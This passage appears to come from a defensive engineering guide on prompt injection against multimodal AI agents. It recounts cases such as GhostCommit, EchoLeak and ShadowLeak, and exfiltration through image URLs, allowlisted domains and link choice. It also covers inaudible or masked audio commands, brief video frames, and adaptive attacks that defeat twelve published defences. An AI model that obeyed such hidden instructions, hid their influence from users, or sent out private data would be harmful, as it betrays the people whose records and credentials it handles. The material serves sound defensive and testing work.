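The researchers also examined 6,480 proposed changes in 300 of the most active public projects. Of the changes that projects accepted, 73% had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. This suggests that many projects can't count on review to catch an image with hidden instructions. Some of the accepted changes were presumably the maintainers' own work, so the figure does not measure how easily a stranger could get such an image accepted.

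The outcome depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in Cursor and in Antigravity, but refused in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. Every other model the researchers tried in Claude Code also refused. The difference is probably because each tool controls which files are loaded and what standing instructions the model receives. The refusals are encouraging, but they were model responses, and a revised image might produce a different one.

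Malwarebytes recommends restricting access to secrets, inspecting attachments that aren't text, and monitoring agents for unusual attempts to read credentials. Restricting access to secrets would have stopped the theft even if the agent had fully obeyed the instructions in the image. Projects can also require a named maintainer to approve any change to a conventions file, along with every image or document it refers to, which gives the reviewer a reason to open the image.

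Neither an agent nor the files it works on should be able to change the agent's permissions. Hightower, who writes about engineering AI agents, reports that Claude Code 2.1.142 and later versions don't let a project's own settings file turn on automatic approval. Only the settings of the user or the user's organisation can do that, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project doesn't also adopt the stranger's choice about approvals.

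Memory needs similar protection because an assistant is supposed to write to it. The receipt assistant might need to remember an employee's department, but it doesn't need to remember a sentence from an invoice. The software can limit memory to a few fixed fields, fill them from typed requests and show the employee what it has stored. It can also block writes to memory for the rest of a session once the model has received a file from an outsider.

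### Asking a person to confirm

People can carefully review only a few approval requests a day, so a product should ask for approval only when an action is hard to reverse, sends something outside the organisation, spends money or changes permissions. For the receipt assistant, that might mean the following.

| Proposed action | Suggested control |
|---|---|
| Read the receipt and look for a duplicate | No prompt |
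| Create a draft claim that matches the company card record | No prompt, and the employee can withdraw the claim |
| Create a claim for a cash payment | The employee compares the amount with the photo |
| Send the employee a standard message | No prompt |
| Email records to someone outside the company | No tool for it, or approval of the recipient and contents |
| Change the account that receives repayments | A separate process outside the assistant |

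These controls assume that the employee is not the attacker.

#### Building the prompt from the actual call

A hidden instruction that tricks a model into proposing a harmful action can also trick it into misdescribing that action. The model might propose emailing a colleague's records to a stranger and summarise this as "send the confirmation". If the product displays only that summary, the user thinks they are approving a confirmation email, and the software sends the records. Ordinary code should therefore write the approval prompt from the tool call that will run.

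1. The code reads the tool's name and arguments from the proposed call.
2. It replaces internal codes with their meaning. "Record set 88213" might become "a colleague's expense records, January to June, 212 entries".
3. It displays the details in a fixed layout, with the full email address of every recipient and a notice if any are outside the company. Wording that came from a file appears as quoted plain text, so that it can't pass for part of the prompt.
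4. After the user approves, it stores a fingerprint of the call, a short code that changes if the tool or any argument changes.
5. Just before running the call, it computes the fingerprint again.

The last step enforces the rule

run only if H(tool, arguments) = H(approved tool, approved arguments)

where H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Without this check, a user could approve one recipient while a later step substituted another. Each approval should cover a single call and expire after a few minutes.

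The prompt should also show where the request came from, because users should be more suspicious of an action that followed from reading invoice.jpg, sent by an outside address, than of one they asked for themselves. Provenance labels can supply this information.

#### How often people approve without reading

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* described a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was around 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests.

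The study is large enough to show that its testers mostly approved the command, and they did not know what the researchers were measuring. But they were paid participants and may have been less careful than people guarding their own accounts. The 97% figure is weaker evidence, since most requests are harmless and a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. The study also provides little evidence about rare, specific prompts. An employee who gets one request a month to email records to an unknown address might read it, and nobody in the study faced that situation.

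Settings that approve everything by default remove even the small chance of a refusal, as the "trust" option did for Gemini CLI.

#### Having a classifier review each call

Anthropic replaced most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that examines each tool call before it runs. This "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

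Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Willison is convinced that this is better than constant prompts, but points out that the other 11% would have run. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attempts covered 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts on one scenario tend to have the same result. If each scenario counts as one independent case, the result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The scenarios were for coding agents, so the results may not apply to an assistant that reads receipts.

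Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions presented it as a normal part of the setup. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, and recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment. A classifier can reasonably take over the many small approvals that people no longer read, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard where a single mistake would be disastrous.

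### Closing the ways out

Data can leave an assistant without anyone sending a message. In the 2023 attack on Bard, loading an image was enough.

| Route | How data leaves | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The screen loads an address that contains the data | Load no images from outside addresses |
| Link in an answer | The user clicks on it | Allow only links from the company's own records |
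| Web search or page request | The request contains the data | Allow only addresses that the user typed or a trusted tool supplied |
| Email or chat message | The text, an attachment or an embedded image | Fixed recipients and templates, with outside images removed |
| Code commit | The agent writes secrets into code that others can read | Keep secrets out of reach and review the change |
| Content passed to another agent | The second agent has tools that the first lacks | Keep the data's labels and apply the stricter permissions |

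#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, used the first of these routes. Copilot can search an organisation's email, files and chats. Aim Security showed that an outsider could email an employee and wait for them to ask Copilot an ordinary question. If Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, instructions in the email made it put confidential details into the address of an image. The image was used only to send data out, as the instructions themselves were text.

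*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes four safeguards that failed one after another. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it was worded like a normal business request. A filter that removed outside links from answers did not recognise one way of writing them. The chat window then loaded the image automatically, so the user didn't have to click. A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

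Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft from a production AI system. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 attack on Bard, which sent data out by the same route, or with Willison's list of similar flaws in more than a dozen products since April 2023. EchoLeak matters more for showing that one patient attacker can get past several imperfect filters. If the chat window had blocked outside images, the automatic leak would have failed whether or not the other three safeguards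 worked.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim Security's researchers, who argued more broadly that an email from someone without privileges "should not be able to relate to privileged data". CaMeL's data-flow rules are one way to enforce this. A simpler way is to exclude outsiders' emails from any search that also covers confidential files, though this makes answers less complete.

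#### Lists of permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations is only as safe as what each destination allows. Besides the Teams service in EchoLeak, Willison describes three lists that let data out:

- Salesforce's list for its Agentforce product still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought the domain and received customer data there (September 2025).
- Antigravity's default list included a public site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests (November 2025).
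- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could reach Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker with an account could receive uploaded files (January 2026).

In the Cowork case, the domain was legitimate but the account belonged to the attacker, so the list should specify the account and permitted operation as well as the domain. A gateway outside the agent's environment can enforce this by removing any credentials from an outgoing request and adding the company's own. Someone also has to review the list regularly, remove domains the company no longer owns and exclude services that fetch other addresses.

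Even a fixed set of addresses can leak a little. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which prevented a misled model from adding private data to an address. It also accepted links on pages it had already opened, and in July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could learn from which link the model chose. A choice among n links reveals up to

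log₂ n

bits of information. With 26 links, that is about 4.7 bits, or one letter, and a series of choices can spell out a name. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

Messages to the user need the same checks as messages to strangers. In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email a user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, which sent data to an attacker when the user opened the email. The data could include links that downloaded the user's files without a login. The designers presumably considered the user a safe recipient, but the email program could connect to any server.

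OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to most individual ChatGPT users in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests without relying on a model's judgement. OpenAI says a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, described the mode as being for people at higher risk who will accept fewer features. Willison thinks the mode looks very good, but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

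#### Code commits and other agents

Scanners that check new code for passwords recognise them by their usual form, so they missed GhostCommit's disguised copy. These scanners still help catch accidental leaks, but keeping secrets out of an agent's reach and having a person review its changes before they become public are more reliable defences when the agent has been misled.

When one agent passes its work to another, limiting the first agent's tools may achieve nothing. Suppose the receipt assistant can't send email but can leave a note for a travel assistant that can send email. A hidden instruction could make the receipt assistant put private records in the note and ask the travel assistant to forward them. The software that connects the agents should treat the note as an outgoing message, check who may read its contents, and give the travel assistant no more authority when acting on the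 note than the receipt assistant had.

### What to log

If money goes missing or records turn up outside the company, an investigator has to trace the action back to the file that caused it, so the logs must link each stage to the one before.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original file, its fingerprint, its sender and its uploader | Who supplied the file and which other sessions used it |
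| Exact image sent to the model, with the resizing method and software version | Whether text appeared that was not legible in the original |
| Extracted text and every other item in the model's input | Which other sources could have contained the instruction |
| Model version, system prompt and list of tools | How to repeat the session under the same conditions |
| Each proposed tool call, its arguments, the decision to allow or block it, and the result | What the agent attempted and what it did |
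| Each confirmation prompt as displayed, with the person's answer and the time | Whether the person had accurate information |
| Outgoing requests and changes to memory | What left the system and what might affect later sessions |

If the provider resizes images on its own servers, the developer's log may not contain the version the model received. This is another reason to resize images before sending them. Storing the copies is usually cheap. A company that processes 1,000 receipts a day at half a megabyte each would need about 45 gigabytes to keep 90 days of them.

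The assistant's answer is not a reliable record of its sources. In EchoLeak, the hostile email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee had no sign that an outsider's message had influenced the answer. Reddy and Gujral connect this concealment to the US government's security controls for audit records. Software outside the model should therefore list every item it places in the model's input, whether or not the answer mentions it.

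Logs from users' computers may also fail to show a leak. ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring of company devices would necessarily have shown the transfer. Before an incident, a company that uses a hosted agent should find out which server-side records the provider keeps and how quickly customers can get them.

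Suppose the finance department discovers an unexpected email containing expense records. An investigator can trace the outgoing request to a tool call, then to a session, and then to that session's inputs, which include item 4071, the hotel's invoice. If the session had a dozen inputs, the investigator can rerun it in an isolated environment with imitation tools, leaving out one input at a time. Each version needs several runs because a model may respond differently to the same input. If the unwanted call disappears whenever item 4071 is missing, the invoice is the likely cause, and the investigator can use its fingerprint to find every other session that used it.

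These logs contain receipts, private records and live hostile instructions. The agent should not be able to edit them, only a few people should be able to read them, and the company should delete them on a fixed schedule. An investigator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the logs exposes it to the same instructions, so that assistant should have no tools that could carry them out.

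## What changes with audio and video

Limits on tools and outgoing data work the same way whatever kind of file misled the model. The earlier stages change when a product accepts audio or video, because nobody can check a recording at a glance. Suppose the expenses assistant now accepts spoken requests, voice notes from suppliers and short videos of damaged goods. An employee may play a voice note once, in a noisy office, and never learn what the software extracted from it.

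### From a recording to the model

A digital recording stores sound as a series of numbers, often 48,000 per second. Speech models commonly use 16,000 per second, so software resamples the recording. The software must first filter out sounds too high for the lower rate, because aliasing would otherwise turn them into lower ones. It may also reduce noise, and it cuts long recordings into segments.

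Products process speech in one of two ways. In a cascade, a speech-recognition program writes a transcript, and the language model receives only the text. An end-to-end model takes in the sound itself. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this, which some models combine. One replaces short stretches of sound with entries from a fixed list of audio tokens. The other projects features of the sound into the same space as the text vectors, much as other models do with image patches. Cascades are slower and lose tone of voice and background sound, so newer models tend to be end-to-end.

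A cascade produces a transcript that the product can check, log and display. With an end-to-end model, a separate program has to make the transcript, which may not match the words that influenced the model, just as OCR can read an image differently from a vision-language model. *Multimodal prompt injection* (Schneider, 2026) describes an extreme case from 2024. Researchers found a short sound that, when placed before speech, made OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper return no text more than 97% of the time, which would have left a filter that relied on the transcript with nothing to check.

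A system can also give a transcript more authority than it should. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes tampered speech models that inserted an instruction into the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. Software passed the transcript on as the user's message, and all four agents tested made harmful bank transfers in a simulation. The attacker had altered the speech model rather than the recording, but a hostile recording could also exploit a transcript without a provenance label, just as an image can exploit unlabelled OCR text.

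### What audio attacks have achieved

Audio can contain instructions that a model processes but a listener doesn't notice or understand. Another voice can mask a spoken instruction, or the instruction can be in a language the listener doesn't know. Some attacks use sounds too high for people to hear, and others alter a recording so slightly that the change sounds like a little room echo.

Chen and colleagues studied slight alterations to audio, using an attack they call AudioHijack. Hong and colleagues added speech to recordings, as did Hou, He and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, played or mixed in a second command while the user was speaking.

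| Study | How the audio arrived | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, May 2025 | Files | The model followed the injected speech | Over 90 percentage points between the best and worst of five models |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Files, including some sent to commercial services | The model showed the intended misbehaviour | 79% to 96% on average across types of misbehaviour |
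| Liu and colleagues, July 2026 | Mostly mixed files, with smaller tests through the air | The agent followed the attacker's command in a simulation | 69.1% on Gemini 3 Pro preview, 49.4% on average for 11 models |
| Hong and colleagues, October 2026 | Files | The model fully completed the injected request | 8.5% on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 8.0% on the 7B version |

The rates differ so much partly because Hong and colleagues inserted ordinary speech, while Chen and colleagues computed each alteration for a particular model whose weights they had.

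In Hou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-audio-preview almost completely resisted biased background talk but was among the weakest models against spoken instructions. Models that followed instructions better were generally easier to mislead, though five models are too few to establish a trend. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27.0%, but this may just reflect poor comprehension, since it completed only 42% of ordinary spoken requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro preview.

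#### Attacks on tools

Chen and colleagues gave three open models tools for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email. When the altered audio was meant to make the model read the calendar and then email its contents, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox-v5 and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

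The researchers also sent recordings to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini-latest and 41% on its larger Voxtral-Small-latest. These rates are probably higher than an attacker would get from untested recordings, because the researchers chose 50 that had already worked on a local model. They did not test phones or smart speakers.

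An altered passage is less effective in a longer recording. Attacks that altered 15 seconds of audio made the small model Gemma-3n act as if it could not process audio 97% of the time in a one-minute clip, but 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering a longer passage raised the rate to 89%, so a recording's length alone is not a dependable defence.

#### Attacks through the air

An attacker near a live microphone can play commands through a loudspeaker without anyone uploading a file. In Liu and colleagues' physical tests, attacks from half a metre away succeeded 69% of the time on average when the loudspeaker was directly in front of the device, and 28% when it was at a right angle. At distances of two to five metres, commands in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 single trials on three unnamed models. These trials show that such attacks are possible, but twelve are too few to estimate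 how often they would work.

The researchers then asked 20 volunteers from their laboratory to use the Doubao AI Smartphone, which has a built-in voice agent, while laboratory equipment played the attacks. Commands too high-pitched for people to hear succeeded about 60% of the time, and few participants noticed anything. Participants often noticed speech in an unfamiliar dialect or language but did not understand it. In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker.

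The user may still notice that something went wrong. With the mixed files, the agents completed the user's own request only 25% of the time on average, down from 76% without an attack. An employee who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has some reason to check what the phone did instead.

Schneider also reports success rates of 87% to 88% for AudioJailbreak, a 2025 attack played through loudspeakers to end-to-end models. A jailbreak tries to make a model break its safety rules, so this result is better evidence that audio attacks can work when played aloud than that they can cause unwanted tool calls.

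### Frames, soundtracks and subtitles

A model usually receives only a small selection of a video's frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a two-minute video with 3,600 frames, from which software takes 16 at eight-second intervals. A viewer could easily miss a single frame, which lasts a thirtieth of a second. If the software selects it, that frame makes up one-sixteenth of the frames the model receives.

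Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, describe three ways to select frames:

- Uniform sampling takes frames at fixed intervals.
- Similarity-based sampling starts with more frames and drops near-duplicates.
- Prompt-guided sampling scores frames by their relevance to the user's question and favours the highest.

With uniform sampling, anyone who knows the interval and starting point can work out which frames reach the model. Similarity-based sampling tends to keep a frame that differs from those around it, even if it appears only briefly. Attackers can also manipulate prompt-guided sampling. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) describes slight changes to a video that lower the relevance scores of harmful frames, so that the model never receives them. To deliver a hidden instruction,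 an attacker would instead need to raise the score of the frame containing it.

#### Evidence on video injection

Schneider found little published work on video injection and knew of no major public incident by early 2026. Hong and colleagues' October 2026 tests are among the first measurements. They inserted a clip of white text on black at an arbitrary point in each video. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B fully followed the text's instruction in 26.9% of cases, and the 7B version in 16.3%. Viewers could read the text, and the instruction was only to output a random string, so these results don't show whether a flash too brief to notice could trigger a tool call.

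A warning in the system prompt raised the video attack's success rates to 34.8% and 29.9%. On audio, the warning lowered the 3B model's rate to 5.3% but raised the 7B model's to 11.1%. Training and steering worked much better against these simple attacks. Both ERASE and Lu and colleagues' ARGUS kept full compliance below 1% on audio and video.

Most video research concerns the opposite gap, in which people can see harmful material but the model misses it. Zhu and colleagues tested 11 image-cleaning defences on five open video models, applying them to frames after sampling. Detection rates for harmful content mostly stayed in single digits or at zero. Cleaning can't restore frames that the software never selected. Even when harmful material appeared in every frame, the models often lost it while compressing the pictures. A video model used as a screening tool may therefore miss something that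 a person, or another model, would notice.

#### Separate routes for sound and text

Video files can contain several soundtracks and sets of subtitles. A viewer usually plays one soundtrack with the subtitles off, but software may extract the subtitles and send them to the model as plain text. *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (Willison, May 2023) describes an instruction added to the end of a YouTube video's transcript. A ChatGPT plugin that summarised videos passed the instruction to the model, so the attack didn't require altering the picture or the sound.

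Sound can also be converted to text before it reaches the model. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), one model described each soundtrack in words, and GPT-4o-mini received that description alongside the video. Such a description could include a spoken instruction without indicating that it came from the soundtrack.

At upload, a product can keep one soundtrack, discard unused subtitles and remove text tags, such as titles and comments, from audio files. If it needs the subtitles, it can compare them with a transcript of the soundtrack and flag passages that nobody speaks. Translated subtitles and captions for music would cause false alarms.

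### Controls for sound and video

| Control | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| One provenance label for a recording and everything made from it | Proposed |
| Showing the user the transcript or selected frames | Proposed |
| Telling speakers apart | Tested against a second voice, with many false alarms in meetings |
| Looking for slight alterations in the sound | Tested, with one promising method that needs access to the model |
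| Selecting frames unpredictably | Indirect evidence from tests of other attacks |

#### Labels and previews

The transcript of a supplier's voice note should inherit the recording's label, just as text extracted from an image inherits the image's label. Live speech is harder to label because one microphone picks up everyone in the room. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of audio agents, finds that current defences separately handle who is speaking, whether the speech is meant for the device and which content may guide the agent. Recognising an employee's voice does not establish that the employee authorised an action, because they may be reading a hotel's email aloud.

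Showing the transcript would help with speech that a person heard but did not understand, especially if the product also translated the transcript. This preview is most reliable in a cascade, where the model can receive exactly the text on the screen. With an end-to-end model, a separate transcript of an AudioHijack recording would probably show nothing unusual, because the alteration adds no audible words.

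For video, the product can display the selected frames side by side, so the employee can examine a frame that would pass too quickly to notice during playback. Checking sixteen frames is manageable, but few people would check the hundreds taken from an hour-long recording.

#### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues built a defence called CADV, which does not need a stored sample of the user's voice. It splits the sound into a main track and a secondary one, compares the voices, and transcribes the secondary track. The rule is

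block if the second track is loud enough AND its voice differs AND it contains meaningful words

CADV reduced the average success rate of the study's ten attack methods from 49% to 14%. It was least effective against one kind of inaudible command, which still succeeded 34% of the time, and against foreign speech, which succeeded 29% of the time.

False alarms depended heavily on the background noise. CADV wrongly blocked none of 200 harmless requests with station noise and 1% with bus noise, but 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with the noise of an office meeting. It could suit a phone used in the street, but in a meeting it would block about one harmless request in three. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases. The user should confirm by tapping the screen, because an attacker could play a spoken "yes" through a loudspeaker.

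CADV may also fail if an attacker replays or clones the user's voice, and the researchers left such attacks to future work. CADV suits live commands better than uploaded meeting recordings, which normally contain several voices.

#### Finding slight alterations

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. Adding examples of attacks to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 4%. Comparing the model's output before and after resampling or filtering the sound worked little better than chance, probably because resampling and filtering left the attacker's alteration mostly intact.

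The best detector measured how much attention the model gave to the recording compared with the user's request. It caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of its alerts were correct. When the researchers revised the attack to draw less of the model's attention, the detector caught 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. Like ARGUS, this method needs access to the model's internal calculations.

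#### Choosing frames unpredictably

Suppose software takes one frame every s seconds from a random starting point. The chance that it selects an inserted passage lasting d seconds, where d is shorter than s, is

P = d / s

If text appears for half a second and the system samples one frame every eight seconds from a random starting point, the chance of sampling a frame with the text is about 6%. With a fixed starting point, an attacker who knew the schedule could place the text where it was certain to be sampled. A random start removes that advantage, but an attacker can repeat the passage or upload the video again. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) offers indirect support for varying which frames are sampled, noting that changes to particular frames may fail against models that select frames differently.

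Random selection is much less useful for screening. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) reports that checking a single random frame significantly reduced the success of video jailbreaks, but those videos combined four clips with harmful instructions. A random check would usually miss a half-second insertion.

*Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) introduces InfoShot, a sampler designed to catch brief changes. It divides a video into shots and takes one typical and one unusual frame from each. On 8,000 synthetic videos with insertions shorter than a second, InfoShot selected at least one inserted frame in 84.7%, compared with 12.9% for uniform sampling. Replacing the unusual frame with a random one reduced the figure to 8.7%. TikTok uses InfoShot in video moderation to find brief harmful images.

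Giving an agent the frames InfoShot selects could make an injection more likely to work, because InfoShot tends to select the kind of frame an attacker would insert. It would be safer to use InfoShot only for screening and choose the model's frames separately, from a random starting point. The screening tool should check both sets of frames. The product should then send the model the exact frames that passed instead of the original video, so that the provider's software can't select different ones.

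## Testing the whole chain

Most of the results so far come from tests of one model, filter or resizing method on its own. A product combines many such parts, so it can be safer or weaker than any published figure suggests. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which resisted injections in direct chat better than those from tools and outside content.

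A company therefore needs to test a copy of its own product, with the same model version, system prompt, image library, filters, tools and approval settings. The copy should use imitation accounts. For the receipt assistant, that means an expense database of invented records and a mail server that stores messages without delivering them. If each invented record contains a unique string, testers can search for those strings in everything that leaves the system.

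### Four results for every file

Testers should send files by every route the product accepts, including uploads, email attachments and pictures that a tool opens in old expense records, and record the answers to four questions for each file.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the instruction survive preprocessing? | The exact image and text that the model received |
| Did the model report it? | The reply, and a separate session that asks what text the model can see |
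| Did the model attempt the action? | The proposed tool call, logged before any policy check or approval |
| Did the action take effect? | The imitation database, the stored mail and the network log |

The question about visible text needs a separate session because asking it during the task could make the model more cautious. An optimised pixel pattern contains no words, so testers can check whether it still changes the model's answer after processing. If testers approve every confirmation prompt, the last record shows what would happen with an inattentive user.

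Suppose 200 doctored receipts lead to no false claims. If the instruction survived in only 20 of the resized copies, resizing removed it from the other 180, and a model that accepts larger images might do much worse. If it survived in all 200 and the model proposed a false claim 30 times, the company depends on whatever check blocked those 30 calls. A test that recorded only the final outcome would show zero false claims in both cases. Testers should fill in all four answers even when an earlier one is no, because a model can act on an instruction without fully reporting it, as GPT-4o sometimes did in Zhao and colleagues' web-agent tests.

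#### Replies and tool calls

A model can leak private details through a tool call even when its visible reply looks harmless. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. They gave each model images containing invented personal details, along with a tool for saving notes or sending email. The models copied the labelled detail into the tool call in 309 of 392 valid runs (78.8%). In about 306 of those 309 runs, the detail did not appear in the visible reply, so a tester who read only the replies would have missed nearly every leak.

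#### Attempts and completed actions

An agent may also try to obey an instruction but carry it out badly. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that said it would click a forged authorisation button, then chose coordinates outside it. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose coordinates inside the attacker's target in 42.6% of cases. The share rose to 79.0% when the researchers also counted such near misses and runs in which the agent abandoned the user's task. Some of those near misses could become successful attacks with a later model that clicks more accurately.

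#### Errors by the judge

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes matter most when successes are rare. In *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a majority vote of three models matched human judgements of completed attacks 95% of the time. In 1,000 tests with 20 real successes, a model that wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes would add 49 false ones. Ordinary code can avoid these errors by checking whether the false claim is in the database or the unique string is in the stored mail.

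### Harmless tasks in the same test

An assistant that refuses every file will pass any security test. When Wang and colleagues told the models not to transcribe personal details, copying fell from 78.8% to 2.0%, but 94.2% of runs then made no tool call. Useful runs, which made a tool call but left out the labelled detail, fell from 17.3% to 3.8%.

Testers need three kinds of test files. Ordinary receipts show how often the product completes its normal work. Files with innocent instructions, such as "pay within 30 days" on an invoice, show whether it mistakes everyday business language for an attack. Attacked files should also contain a legitimate task, because an employee still needs a claim filed when a supplier's invoice contains a planted instruction. *AgentCanary* (2026) requires an agent both to reject the planted instruction and to complete the user's task safely. A company can report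 the share of attacked files on which its product does both, alongside the completion rate and false positive rate on clean files.

The attacks should include actions similar to what the user requested. Cao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Sending data in a reply resembles the work the agent is already doing. For the receipt assistant, an instruction to change the amount is therefore a harder test than an unrelated request.

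### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks that someone wrote before the defence existed, or at least without trying to defeat it. Designers can study the set and adjust their defence until it passes, but a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents 21 scenarios in which an automated attacker reads an agent's replies and changes its approach. The attacker's opening attempt succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, but that rate doesn't measure what the attacker can learn from a reply.

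#### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what happens when attackers adapt with plenty of time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose 12 defences of four types:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by marking trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted material.
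- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check, such as whether the model can still repeat a secret phrase after reading the material.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly resist jailbreaks, and the other ten resist prompt injection. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to defeat it. They chose from three kinds of automated attack and a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated attackers sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring.

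The next table covers eight set-ups on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office tasks. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
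| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, with or without a defence, so that test could not show whether a defence worked. Adaptive attacks, however, succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it.

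Training was no more effective. The Meta SecAlign model failed against 5% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones, although the same training method stopped every simple image instruction in Hong and colleagues' tests.

People were still the strongest attackers. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people somewhat, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run.

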